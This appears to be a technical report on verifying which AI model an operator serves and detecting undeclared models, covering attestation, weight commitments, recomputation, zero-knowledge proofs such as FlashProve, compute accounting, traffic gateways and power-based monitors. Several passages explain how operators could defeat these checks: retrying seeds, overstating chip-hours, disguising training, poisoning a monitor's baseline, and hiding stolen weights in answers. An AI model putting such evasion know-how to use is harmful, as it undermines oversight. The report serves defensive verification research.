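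A verifier can limit the damage to its existing evidence by depositing a hash of each report with an independent party on the day it receives the report. It can then show later that the report existed before anyone could have forged it. Hashes are a separate kind of cryptography, so commitments to weights could remain sound even if a signature method failed.

### Machines that never attest

Attestation can show that a declared model is running on a particular machine, but it gives no information about other machines. If an operator owns 10,000 GPUs and 9,000 of them produce valid reports, the verifier has no evidence about the remaining 1,000 and may not know they exist. Apple's hardware ledger has the same limit, because it covers only the machines that belong to the service.

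Some machines cannot use GPU attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* notes that NVIDIA's system requires data-centre hardware, which excludes consumer graphics cards, and that it doesn't show where a machine is. According to *FlashProve-Next*, GPU attestation also does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic runs Claude on both, as well as on NVIDIA's GPUs. Google offers a private inference service on TPUs, but its first release relied on an outside auditor's review of the design, and Google promised further attestation later.

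Attestation can also leave gaps in time. A machine that attests to the declared model at nine o'clock can restart with different software at ten. A customer who checks each new connection would notice, since the new software would fail the check or lack the old encryption key, but a regulator who collects one report a day would not. Frequent reports from every known chip would narrow these gaps, but the verifier would first need a complete list of the chips, from a registry or from sensors and inspections.

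## Checking individual answers by recomputation or cryptographic proof

Attestation shows what software a machine is running, but the verifier has to trust the chip maker. Another approach is to check the answer itself. With the same weights, prompt and random choices, a model gives almost exactly the same answer each time, so anyone who holds the weights can repeat the calculation and compare the results. An operator that keeps its weights secret can instead supply a mathematical proof that those weights produced the answer. Both methods need a commitment, because the verifier has to know which weights the operator was supposed to use.

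### Fixing the weights in advance

A published hash of the weights is a simple commitment, but anyone who guesses the weights can hash the guess and compare. If a company secretly sold an unaltered open-weight model as its own, for example, a plain hash would give it away. To hide the weights W completely, the operator joins a long random string, called a salt, to them before hashing:

C = H(salt ‖ W)

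To open the commitment, the operator reveals the salt and the weights, and anyone can recompute C.

The operator can also reveal a small part of the weights. Tinfoil's system, described in the previous section, arranges the hashes of all the blocks in a tree with a single root. To show that one block belongs to the tree, the operator supplies the block and the neighbouring hash at each level on the path to the root. If each hash covers two below it, the tree for a model with 34 million blocks has log₂(34,000,000) ≈ 25 levels, so the path takes 25 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 800 bytes.

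A commitment to the weights alone leaves the operator free to change the system prompt or the sampling settings. *FlashProve-Next* therefore proposes a published identifier that also covers the number format, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens. Editing a hidden prompt changes the identifier, but the operator can reuse the part that covers the weights.

### Recomputing an answer

Anyone can recompute the answers of an open-weight model. For a closed model, the developer could do this to check a cloud company that hosts the model, or an auditor or regulator could do it with a copy of the weights.

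The verifier first checks that its copy of the model matches the commitment. The operator keeps a log of every prompt and answer, with the sampling settings, and gives the verifier a hash of the log. The verifier waits until it has the hash before choosing entries at random and running them through its copy. This takes much less time than generating the answers did, because the verifier already has the full text and can process all the token positions together instead of one after another.

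Operators may recognize test prompts and treat them differently. Checking logged answers avoids this problem because the operator has already answered real users before it learns which answers the verifier will check. As with customer requests, checking about 300 random answers is usually enough to include one from a model that wrote 1% of them. The method misses answers that the operator leaves out of the log, unless users compare their own records with the log. It also requires someone to read users' conversations, which a regulator may be reluctant to do.

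### Why honest runs differ

The verifier can't simply require identical answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that answers to the same prompt vary even at a temperature of 0, both from commercial APIs and from common open-source serving software run on a user's own machine.

One cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each step, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and then does the same after adding the other 0.4. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The order depends on the type of chip and the batch size, which is one reason log probabilities fluctuate, as described earlier. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, storing a number can change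 it by up to 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4%.

These errors rarely change which token the model picks, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different. The verifier therefore feeds the operator's text into its own copy of the model and checks each token given the ones before it, so that one difference doesn't prevent it from comparing the later tokens.

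TOPLOC, a method from 2025, compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce each token. The host stores a compact fingerprint of the largest activations along with the answer. The verifier recomputes the activations from the same text and accepts small numerical differences. A different model usually has very different activations, even when it would have written the same words.

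DiFR, from the same year, can work with the tokens alone if the verifier knows the random seed. The seed is the starting value from which the serving software generates all its random numbers. One standard way to draw a token is to add a random number g_i to the score of every token i and pick the highest total:

token = the i that maximizes z_i/T + g_i, where g_i = −ln(−ln u_i)

Here z_i is the raw score, T is the temperature and u_i is a random number between 0 and 1. This gives each token the same probability as an ordinary draw. A verifier with the seed can regenerate every g_i and work out which token its own copy of the model would have picked.

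| Token | z_i/T | g_i | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| lake | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| sea | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

In this invented example, the verifier's copy picks "lake". If the operator's answer has "river" there, that token's total is 0.6 too low to have been picked. Rounding might explain a gap of 0.01 but is unlikely to explain one this large. Without the seed, "river" would look normal, since it is the most likely token. A verifier adds up such gaps over many tokens, because a substitute model will often pick the same token as the declared model.

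According to *FlashProve-Next*, these methods work well when the verifier has the weights, the unencrypted text and the seed. Customers of a closed model don't have the weights and usually can't see the system prompt either.

### What a shared seed prevents

A shared seed also limits what someone can hide in the answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues consider an attacker who has broken into a developer's servers and wants to steal the model's weights. Anthropic limits how much data can leave its servers, which makes copying a large file slow. But it can't easily restrict the text that customers have asked for, so an attacker could try to encode the weights in the answers. If the verifier knows the seed, text that carries stolen weights will look extremely suspicious, because the model would almost never have produced it with that seed.

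Knowing the seed can greatly reduce how much hidden information a verifier has to allow for. If the choice of words in ordinary text leaves room for 2 bits of hidden information per token, a billion tokens could carry 250 megabytes. If the verifier knows the seed, and only one token in 100 is so close to a tie that rounding could excuse either of two choices, the same text could carry only about 1.25 megabytes.

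The protection is weaker if the operator can choose the seed freely, because the operator could try many seeds and keep the answer it prefers. FlashProve-Next mixes in random values from both the customer and the operator. The operator could still try several values of its own, and *FlashProve-Next* does not claim to prevent this.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. It depends on the fact that checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it.

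Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights. Suppose the weight table W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the input x is (5, 6). The correct result is (17, 39), but the operator claims that it is (17, 40). The verifier picks two random numbers, say r = (7, 2), and uses them to combine the two claimed results into one:

7 × 17 + 2 × 40 = 199

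It then combines the rows of W in the same way, which gives (13, 22), and multiplies by x:

13 × 5 + 22 × 6 = 197

The two numbers differ, so the claim is false. In this example, the false claim would pass only if the second random number was 0. This almost never happens, because proof systems draw the random numbers from a range of often around 2⁶⁴ values. For a large table, the verifier can reuse the combined row for many inputs, which saves most of the work.

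In the toy example the verifier can see W. A real system hides W with the commitment and adds random masks to everything it reveals. The operator must also commit to its result before learning r, because otherwise it could invent a wrong result that passes. If the verifier isn't present to choose r, the software computes r by hashing everything the operator has committed to so far.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) applies this approach to a language model one layer at a time. A model passes its activations through a series of layers, each with its own weights. Let h_ℓ be the activations after layer ℓ. A simplified version of the procedure follows.

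1. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights of all the layers.
2. The verifier sends a prompt. The operator runs the model, records the activations after every layer, and computes the hash c_ℓ = H(h_ℓ) for each.
3. For each layer, the operator proves that the committed weights turn the activations behind c_(ℓ−1) into those behind c_ℓ.
4. The verifier checks every proof against the commitment, checks that each layer starts from the hash with which the previous one ended, and checks that the last hash matches the answer.

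If the operator used other weights in even one layer, it could not produce a valid proof for that layer. Wang puts the chance of a false proof passing at about 3 in 10³⁷ for a model with 32 layers.

Some steps in a language model, such as computing exponentials, have no direct equivalent in the arithmetic of these proofs. NanoZK looks up the results of those steps in tables with 65,536 entries. Using the tables did not measurably change how well the models predicted text.

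The proofs are small, about 83 kilobytes in total for a model with 12 layers, but making them is slow. Proving a single layer with a width of 128 took 94 seconds on an ordinary processor. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, has 12 layers with a width of 768. Wang estimates that a GPU would take about 14 minutes to prove one run through all of them. That delay may be acceptable for a medical or legal decision, but Wang does not intend the system for live conversation.

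### Anthropic's FlashProve

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that works on a far larger model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to detect substitution by a routing service or tampering by an attacker, and as a possible tool for verifying limits on the pace of AI development.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. According to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), a single H100 GPU generated proofs at about 110 tokens per second. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, more than 5,000 times as long.

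FlashProve works in two phases, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). The operator first spends about 39 minutes computing a commitment to the model's weights. Each commitment covers about 16 million requests, and a customer downloads 6.5 megabytes of data for it once. The operator can then make a proof for each request after answering it.

Three design choices account for much of the speed. FlashProve's work grows with the number of weights Maverick uses for each token, about 17 billion, instead of the full 400 billion. It also proves many requests together and loads the weights from the computer's main memory in pieces, so they don't all have to fit on the GPU at once.

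| Requests proved together | Tokens per second | Time for the whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | About 1 minute |
| 24 | 111 | Just under 4 minutes |
| 64 (unreliable on this GPU) | 123 | About 9 minutes |

*FlashProve on one H100, from Razzaq. The first and last times follow from the speeds for requests of 1,024 tokens.*

Each proof is about 19 megabytes, several thousand times the size of the text it covers. Checking one takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor using 24 threads, or 21 seconds using one thread, and requires neither a GPU nor the model's weights.

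Making the proofs takes a lot of GPU time. Anthropic compared FlashProve with ordinary serving software running the same model on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time on average and 94 times as much at the heaviest load (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). An operator that proved every answer would need dozens of GPUs making proofs for each GPU serving customers. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add only 7% to 9% to its GPU time.

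A regulator may need proofs for only a random sample of answers. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove 300 answers of 1,024 tokens in about 46 minutes, and the regulator could check the proofs in about an hour and a half. This would be as likely to expose a substitution as recomputing a sample of the same size, and the regulator would not need the model's weights.

Whoever checks a proof also has to trust FlashProve's software, which Anthropic built with help from Claude. The developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the system's main security properties. They also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, and it agreed with the fast one on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same protocol, so someone has to compare them by hand. The program that makes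 the proofs has no such formal checks. A bug there shouldn't let false proofs through, because the verifier checks each one independently, but it could expose information about the weights.

FlashProve relies on hash functions, which Anthropic expects to withstand quantum computers. NanoZK and many of the signatures used in attestation rely on the difficulty of problems that a large quantum computer could solve.

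### Limits of FlashProve

FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens per request, about 770 words. That is enough for a short question and answer, but an AI agent working on a program may read hundreds of pages. In August 2026, another company, Attestable, announced a proof system with a limit of 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Attestable's measurements also came from a single H100, and the company labelled them alpha results.

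A more serious limit is that FlashProve proves the output of an integer version of the model, because proof systems of this kind work with whole numbers. Commercial servers normally use floating-point numbers, which round differently. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the two versions diverge in long texts and can pick different tokens when the random draw is close to a tie. Even an honest operator cannot prove an answer that contains a token on which the two versions differ.

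A missing proof is therefore weak evidence of substitution unless the operator serves the integer version itself or the verifier knows how often proofs fail for honest answers. Failures can also leak information about the model's hidden activations to someone who sends enough requests and records which ones fail, because whether a proof is possible depends on those activations.

FlashProve is still a research prototype. *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it.

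### Proving random parts of the real computation

FlashProve-Next, also from November 2026, is by Liang Song, an independent researcher with no stated connection to Anthropic. Unlike FlashProve, it checks the floating-point calculation that the server actually performed, and it proves only a random sample of the steps.

While the server answers a request, extra software records the inputs and outputs of each matrix multiplication and of some other steps. The operator then commits to the whole record. A hash of that commitment determines which steps the operator must prove, so the operator cannot know which ones before committing.

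For each selected step, the proof recomputes the result from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output matches it to within the rounding error expected for that chip type and number format. Because every check starts from the server's recorded inputs, small errors do not build up from one layer to the next.

The sample has to be large enough to catch an operator that tries repeatedly. Let σ be the share of the computation that is wrong, weighted by its cost. A single random check misses the wrong part with probability 1 − σ, and k independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)^k. After an unlucky selection, however, the operator could alter a random value in its record, compute a new hash and get a new selection. If it can do this Q times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is at most Q(1 − σ)^k. To keep this chance below ε, the system needs

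Q(1 − σ)^k ≤ ε, so k ≥ log₂(Q/ε) / log₂(1/(1 − σ))

FlashProve-Next allows for Q = 2⁶⁴ attempts over the lifetime of the service and sets ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. With σ = 0.5, the denominator is 1 and

k ≥ 64 + 40 = 104

Song uses 105, the number the formula gives if ε is half as large. The system draws 105 samples from each of three pools, which cover processing the prompt, processing the generated tokens, and randomly choosing each token, so one proof contains 315 samples. Catching smaller violations requires many more samples.

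| Threshold σ | Samples per pool from the formula | Samples per pool in FlashProve-Next | Total | Cost of proving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 104 | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 203 | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 324 | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 685 | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

Most of the 105 samples are needed because the operator can retry. In a second mode, an outside party supplies the randomness after the operator has committed to its record. Song allows for only 2³⁰ attempts in this mode and accepts an error of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The formula then gives 50 samples per pool, and FlashProve-Next uses 51, or 153 in total. A regulator that can send the operator a random number for each audit would probably prefer this mode.

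### What the thresholds let through

The guarantee applies only to violations at or above the threshold. At the default setting, it does not cover an operator that skips just under half of the computation in a pool, or replaces just under half of the tokens, in every answer.

Random checks will often catch smaller violations too. If 10% of the computation in one pool is wrong, 105 random samples will miss all of it about once in 64,000 attempts. An operator with only one attempt would almost certainly be caught, but one that could retry millions of times might eventually go undetected.

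Song defends the high threshold by arguing that the most profitable substitutions affect most of the computation. If an operator sends a request to a cheaper model, nearly every step in the record is wrong. In a test, quantizing all the matrix multiplications made steps that account for 68% of the computation wrong. The figure was 100% under the system's stricter accounting, which also counts against a step any errors in the steps that feed into it. Switching between two models within one answer would require keeping both in memory and would save less than half the cost.

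This argument is less reassuring for a regulator than for a customer who suspects a seller of cutting costs. An operator might want to alter a few words on a sensitive subject even though this would save no money, and *FlashProve-Next* excludes such small changes from its guarantee.

It also misses some ways of saving computation. When a model reads a long text, it gives most earlier tokens almost no weight, and skipping those tokens changes the result by no more than rounding would. For Qwen3-4B, Song estimated that an operator could save at most 12% to 15% of the computation this way with 4,000 tokens of text, and 34% to 55% with 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Recording one more number per step would reduce the savings to 6% to 8% for the shorter text and 19% to 37% for the longer ones. The guarantee also does not cover some unusual shortcuts designed around the system's checks, and a few of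 these shortcuts could save far more.

### How far FlashProve-Next has been tested

Song has run the system in full only on a very small model.

| Model | What Song ran | Time to make | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Complete proof with 153 samples | 450 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Qwen3-4B | Development run with few samples | Not given | Not given |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One part of the proof, with visible weights | 1.5 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

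The smallest of these has 0.6 billion weights, so FlashProve's test model was more than 600 times as large. FlashProve also made a proof for a single request to that model in about a minute, though on a different GPU. Checking samples should eventually take much less computation than proving everything, but these results do not yet show this. Song also has not finished proving that the version that produced the 450-second result keeps the weights hidden.

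FlashProve-Next needs more preparation than FlashProve. For Qwen3-0.6B, proving that the published identifier was well formed took about an hour on a consumer GPU. The encoded weights take up to 64 bytes each, so a model the size of Maverick would need about 26 terabytes. The special rule for drawing tokens reduced output by 4% to 7% in a test on Qwen3-0.6B.

In tests on five models, the rounding limits rejected none of 1.85 million honest matrix calculations. This is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.6 per million calculations. With 210 samples from the two computation pools, that rate could produce one false alarm in roughly 3,000 honest answers, while Song's target is one in a million. Song relies on a mathematical argument to support the lower rate, which assumes that each chip's rounding errors stay within the stated limits.

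### Linking the proof to an evaluation

Even a perfect proof shows only that an answer came from the committed weights, not that an auditor evaluated those weights. An operator could have one model tested, publish a commitment to another, and truthfully prove that every answer came from the second. A valid proof also does not reveal how good or how large the committed model is. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a valid proof does not establish how much computing went into an answer.

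An auditor can test a model without seeing its weights, and others can later confirm that the same model is being served. The operator publishes its commitment to the weights before the auditor reveals any questions, then supplies a proof with each test answer. The auditor checks the proofs and publishes the score together with the commitment. Later, a customer or regulator checks the proof for an ordinary answer against the same commitment. If the proof is valid, the answer came from the weights the auditor tested, because the operator cannot find two sets of weights that match one commitment.

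Imamura's certificates, described in the previous section, also link a test score to a hash of the weights, but the auditor has to trust the chip that signs the certificates. With proofs, the auditor relies on mathematics and the verification software instead.

Proofs would be practical for a short test. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could generate proofs for 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each in about two and a half hours. The auditor would have to download 19 gigabytes of proofs and spend almost five hours checking them on one machine. But many of the most important safety tests run far longer than 1,024 tokens, because they give a model tools and let it work on a task.

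The commitment also has to cover any filters and system prompts that the rule requires to stay the same. After each weight update, the operator needs a new commitment, and the regulator has to decide whether the old evaluation still applies.

Like attestation, proofs cannot show that the operator runs no other models. A proof covers one answer and, according to *FlashProve-Next*, does not show which GPU did the computation. A verifier looking for an undeclared model would have to count the operator's chips, including those that make the proofs. With FlashProve, proving 1% of all answers would occupy almost as many GPUs as generating all the answers.

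## Accounting for compute and finding undeclared models

Proofs, attestations and tests on answers cover only models that the verifier already knows about. To check that no other model is running, the verifier has to account for how the operator's chips are used, which researchers call compute accounting. An AI chip can do only a limited amount of work in an hour, so if an operator can show what each of its chips did in each hour, it has no capacity left for an undeclared workload, meaning any training or model use that it hasn't reported.

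### Adding up the chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how this would work in a data centre. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips do, and the verifier checks the entries, for instance by re-running some of the declared work. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. If the data centre has N chips, the period lasts T hours, and each declared job j occupied n_j chips for t_j hours, the remainder is

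R = N × T − Σ_j n_j t_j

Suppose inspectors count 10,000 chips and examine a 720-hour month, which gives 7.2 million available chip-hours. The operator declares jobs totaling 6.9 million chip-hours, and the verifier accepts them. The remaining 300,000 chip-hours are about 4% of the total, enough to keep about 417 chips busy all month.

Hardware failures may be an innocent explanation for the missing hours. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses Meta's records from training Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the data centre in the example would have about 144 failures a month. If a single training job occupied all the chips and each failure stopped it for 12.5 minutes, the failures would explain all 300,000 hours. If each server of eight chips worked independently,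 each failure would have to keep a server idle for 11 days, which is much less plausible. The verifier can compare the failure logs with the kind of work the operator declared. For rented chips, the cloud company's usage records provide a second count of the hours.

An operator can also hide chip-hours by overstating how many its declared jobs needed. If a job needed 900 chip-hours and the operator reports 1,000, it has 100 to use elsewhere that don't appear in the remainder. Doing this with every job in the example would free 690,000 chip-hours, more than twice the visible remainder. Baker and colleagues want verifiers to estimate how fast each job could have run and treat unnecessarily slow work as a warning sign, but they list making such estimates as an unsolved research problem. Slow work is also weak evidence on its own, because honest engineers write inefficient code too.

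### Too small to train, large enough to serve

Whether 417 chips matter depends on the rule. An American executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. The A100, a GPU from 2020, can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In 300,000 chip-hours, such GPUs could perform at most

300,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.4 × 10²³ operations

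That is about 0.3% of the threshold. At this pace, the unexplained chips would take almost 25 years to reach it, and chips ten times as fast would take two and a half years. A verifier who only enforces a limit on large training runs could reasonably ignore the unexplained compute.

Serving a finished model takes far less compute than training one. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a GPU in a large cluster generates 2,000 tokens per second, so 417 GPUs would produce about 72 billion tokens a day. That is enough for an operator to give 1,000 engineers 72 million tokens each per day from a model unknown outside the company.

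A copy of a model needs only a few chips. An H200 GPU has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight can hold a model whose weights take up a terabyte. The 417 chips have room for 52 copies. One copy running all month uses 5,760 chip-hours, or 0.08% of the data centre's total. To rule out one hidden copy, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.9% of the chip-hours. A 1% error in the declared hours would be enough to hide nearly 100 chips.

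### What the treaty proposals cover

Baker and colleagues' proposal would not cover as few as 417 chips, because it exempts smaller projects to avoid intruding on them. Organizations would declare which large clusters they own and what they run on them, including the weights and usage data. Technology that keeps the contents confidential would process these declarations. Inspectors would then look for undeclared work on known clusters and for undeclared clusters.

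An operator that wants to cheat will pick whichever check it is most likely to pass, so a verification system is only as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own.

| Layer | Possible sign of undeclared work | Could it identify the model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed logs of everything a chip runs | Yes, if the logs cover the weights | Current chips may not resist a determined operator |
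| Network taps | Data that doesn't fit the declared work | Often, if the verifier can replay the data | Suitable devices still need development |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Jobs that are too slow or use too much power | Rarely | Many kinds of work look alike |
| Whistleblowers | A report from someone who knows | Yes | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictory accounts | Yes | Staff may lie successfully |
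| National intelligence | Intercepted messages or human sources | Sometimes | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

*The layers and most of the weaknesses come from Baker and colleagues.*

If three verification layers each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a hidden model, together they would expose it 87.5% of the time. But layers can fail for the same reason. If the model runs on unregistered chips in another building, the network taps and power meters in the declared data centre will both miss it. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need the least preparation and give the verifier the best chance of learning which model is involved.

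Scher and Thiergart concentrate on preventing large training runs, and one of their most promising methods would do little about deployment. They suggest linking chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Training a large model across many groups would then be impractical, because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. Text answers are tiny by comparison, so the groups could still serve models efficiently, as the method intends. A group of 128 H200s could hold 16 copies of a one-terabyte model, and the slow connections would not reveal which model it was.

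To verify rules about deployment, Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to keep a model's weights from leaving a data centre, and close monitoring of that data centre. They call the task difficult because the verifier has to know about every running copy. The verifier also has to know which weights to guard, so the approach does not help much with a model the operator never declared.

### Recording everything that enters or leaves

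A hidden model is not much use unless someone can send it requests and read its answers. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway to catch this traffic. It sits on every cable that links the data centre's chips to the outside world and hashes all data passing in either direction. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator has to keep the data.

The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a separate secure facility. The facility checks the data against the hash, then re-runs the request on the declared model to see whether it gives the recorded answer. An undeclared model's answer should fail this test, even if only the operator's engineers saw that answer.

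If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one, however much traffic there is. But a small team's use of a hidden model could be a much smaller share of a busy data centre's traffic. If only 0.01% of the records are false, the same number of checks has a 27% chance of catching any, and the verifier would need about 32,000 checks to reach 96%.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends, and the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier. The gateway also prevents the operator from hiding messages in the adjustable fields around the data or in the timing of packets. It overwrites those fields with random numbers that both sides generate together, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule.

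Answers can still carry hidden information. A verifier who re-runs a request has to allow for small rounding differences, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate could hide 0.1 bits of data per token. With 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. With 10,000 GPUs, the rate falls to 2 megabits per second and smuggling out the model would take 46 days, but that rate could also carry over 100,000 tokens of a hidden model's answers every second. These are worst cases, in which every chip serves customers at full speed and the operator controls every answer. Software that makes the calculations exactly reproducible would remove most of this capacity for hidden data.

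The gateway also cannot detect work that stays inside the data centre. For example, a hidden model could write training data for another model on the same network, and nothing would cross the gateway until the second model went into use. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps to the internal network. Baker and colleagues propose similar devices that would record random samples of the data passing between racks, servers or individual chips.

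So far the gateway is only a design. A simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single data-centre link often carries 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Even with a finished gateway, inspectors would need to make sure that the data centre had no other way to communicate, such as a hidden radio link.

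### Telling training from inference by power use

Power measurements can show what a chip is doing without exposing its data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the counters built into NVIDIA's GPUs, which report figures such as power, temperature and memory use. They took readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, then trained a classifier to decide whether a GPU was training a model. It was right 98.2% of the time. It wrongly flagged 3.1% of non-training work, so 10,000 GPUs that each ran one inference job would produce roughly 300 false alarms.

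The researchers also disguised training in 20 ways, improving the disguises and the classifier over five rounds. On the hardest cases, the classifier's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. The method assumes that the operator can't alter the readings. An operator normally controls the software that collects them, so the chips would need extra protection before a regulator could rely on the method.

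In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped their own probe around the power cables of an H200 GPU. They recorded 930 five-second traces covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training stands out mainly because the chip regularly pauses its other calculations to update the weights, which briefly lowers the power draw.

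They then tried four ways of making training look like inference. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it had never seen the method. It caught the fourth, which mixes small updates with a lot of inference, 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Gargiulo and Kulp's 97% figure is for models that their classifier had not seen during its own training. The classifier works on these models because it relies on features that training runs of different models share, so it can't identify which model is running. It puts all inference in one category, whether the chip is serving the declared model or a secret one. Average power use doesn't identify the model either. *WattGPU* (2026) measured 42 language models and found that, at full load, most GPUs drew close to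 their rated maximum whichever model they ran.

Both experiments put instruments on individual chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead proposes a single meter on the supply to a whole data centre. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the total power rises and falls regularly. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise kept 13% of runs hidden for a full day, but with it a small test model needed 93% more compute to learn as much. The researchers have not yet tried the method in a real data centre.

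In those simulations, the honest operator serves a model, so the meter should not flag serving. This makes the meter useful for enforcing a ban on training, but it won't detect an undeclared model that only answers requests.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

A verifier can also check whether a chip's behaviour matches the work its operator declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 running a small language model with 168 million weights. The detector learned only from recordings of permitted work (reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle). It flagged any five-second window that differed too much from those recordings, and raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows.

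Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, inside ordinary inference. The monitor found all 188 episodes that the recordings didn't cut off, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But the chip was idle for most of that time and generated tokens for less than half an hour, so the false-alarm rate in normal service could be much higher.

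The method depends on an accurate baseline, built from two sets of recordings. The first trains the detector to recognize permitted work, and the second sets the alarm threshold. When Kimpson left idle time out of both sets, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A verifier would quickly notice that mistake. When idle time was missing from only the first set, its unusual scores in the second pushed the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms during permitted work, so it appeared to be working.

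An operator could cause a similar failure by training a model while the verifier records the baseline. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the threshold reduced detection of the best-hidden run to zero. A verifier can test a monitor by running training that the monitor should flag. This test exposed the mistake with idle time, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of the training. It did not expose the corrupted threshold, because the monitor still flagged almost all ordinary training and missed only disguised training. The test therefore has to resemble the hidden work the verifier is worried about, and inspectors need to watch the operator while they record the baseline.

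An alarm from this monitor means that the chip is doing undeclared work, which may or may not be training. The monitor also stayed in alarm for 99.8% of the time when the chip did undeclared non-AI work, so in principle it could react to an undeclared model. But Kimpson used the same small model throughout, and the experiment therefore does not show whether a second model answering requests would look different from the first.

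Making the detector more sensitive could cause more false alarms. It already flagged every window of prompt reading when the baseline lacked that activity, although the model was the same. With a baseline from a single session, it also flagged 29% of the same token generation on other days. An operator with dozens of models and constantly changing traffic would need a much larger baseline, and Kimpson did not test how well the method works with one.

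### How much work a power meter can miss

Every calculation uses energy, so a verifier might hope to work out from a chip's total energy use how much computing it did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why this gives only a loose limit. They model a chip's power as

P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is the power that goes to everything else. The energy per operation is not fixed. On an A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on which numbers the chip multiplied. An operator could do the declared work with cheap numbers, let the verifier assume that they were expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work.

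Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work occupies, and β the hidden work as a share of the same capacity. The meter cannot rule out any β up to the smaller of two limits:

energy: β = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b

capacity: β = (1 − h) × γ

Here r_hidden is the energy that a hidden operation needs, and b allows for uncertainty about P₀. The factor γ is 2, because an A100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The cheapest hidden operation needs 0.51 picojoules, and b is about 0.26. If the declared work occupies 42% of the chip, the energy limit is

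0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

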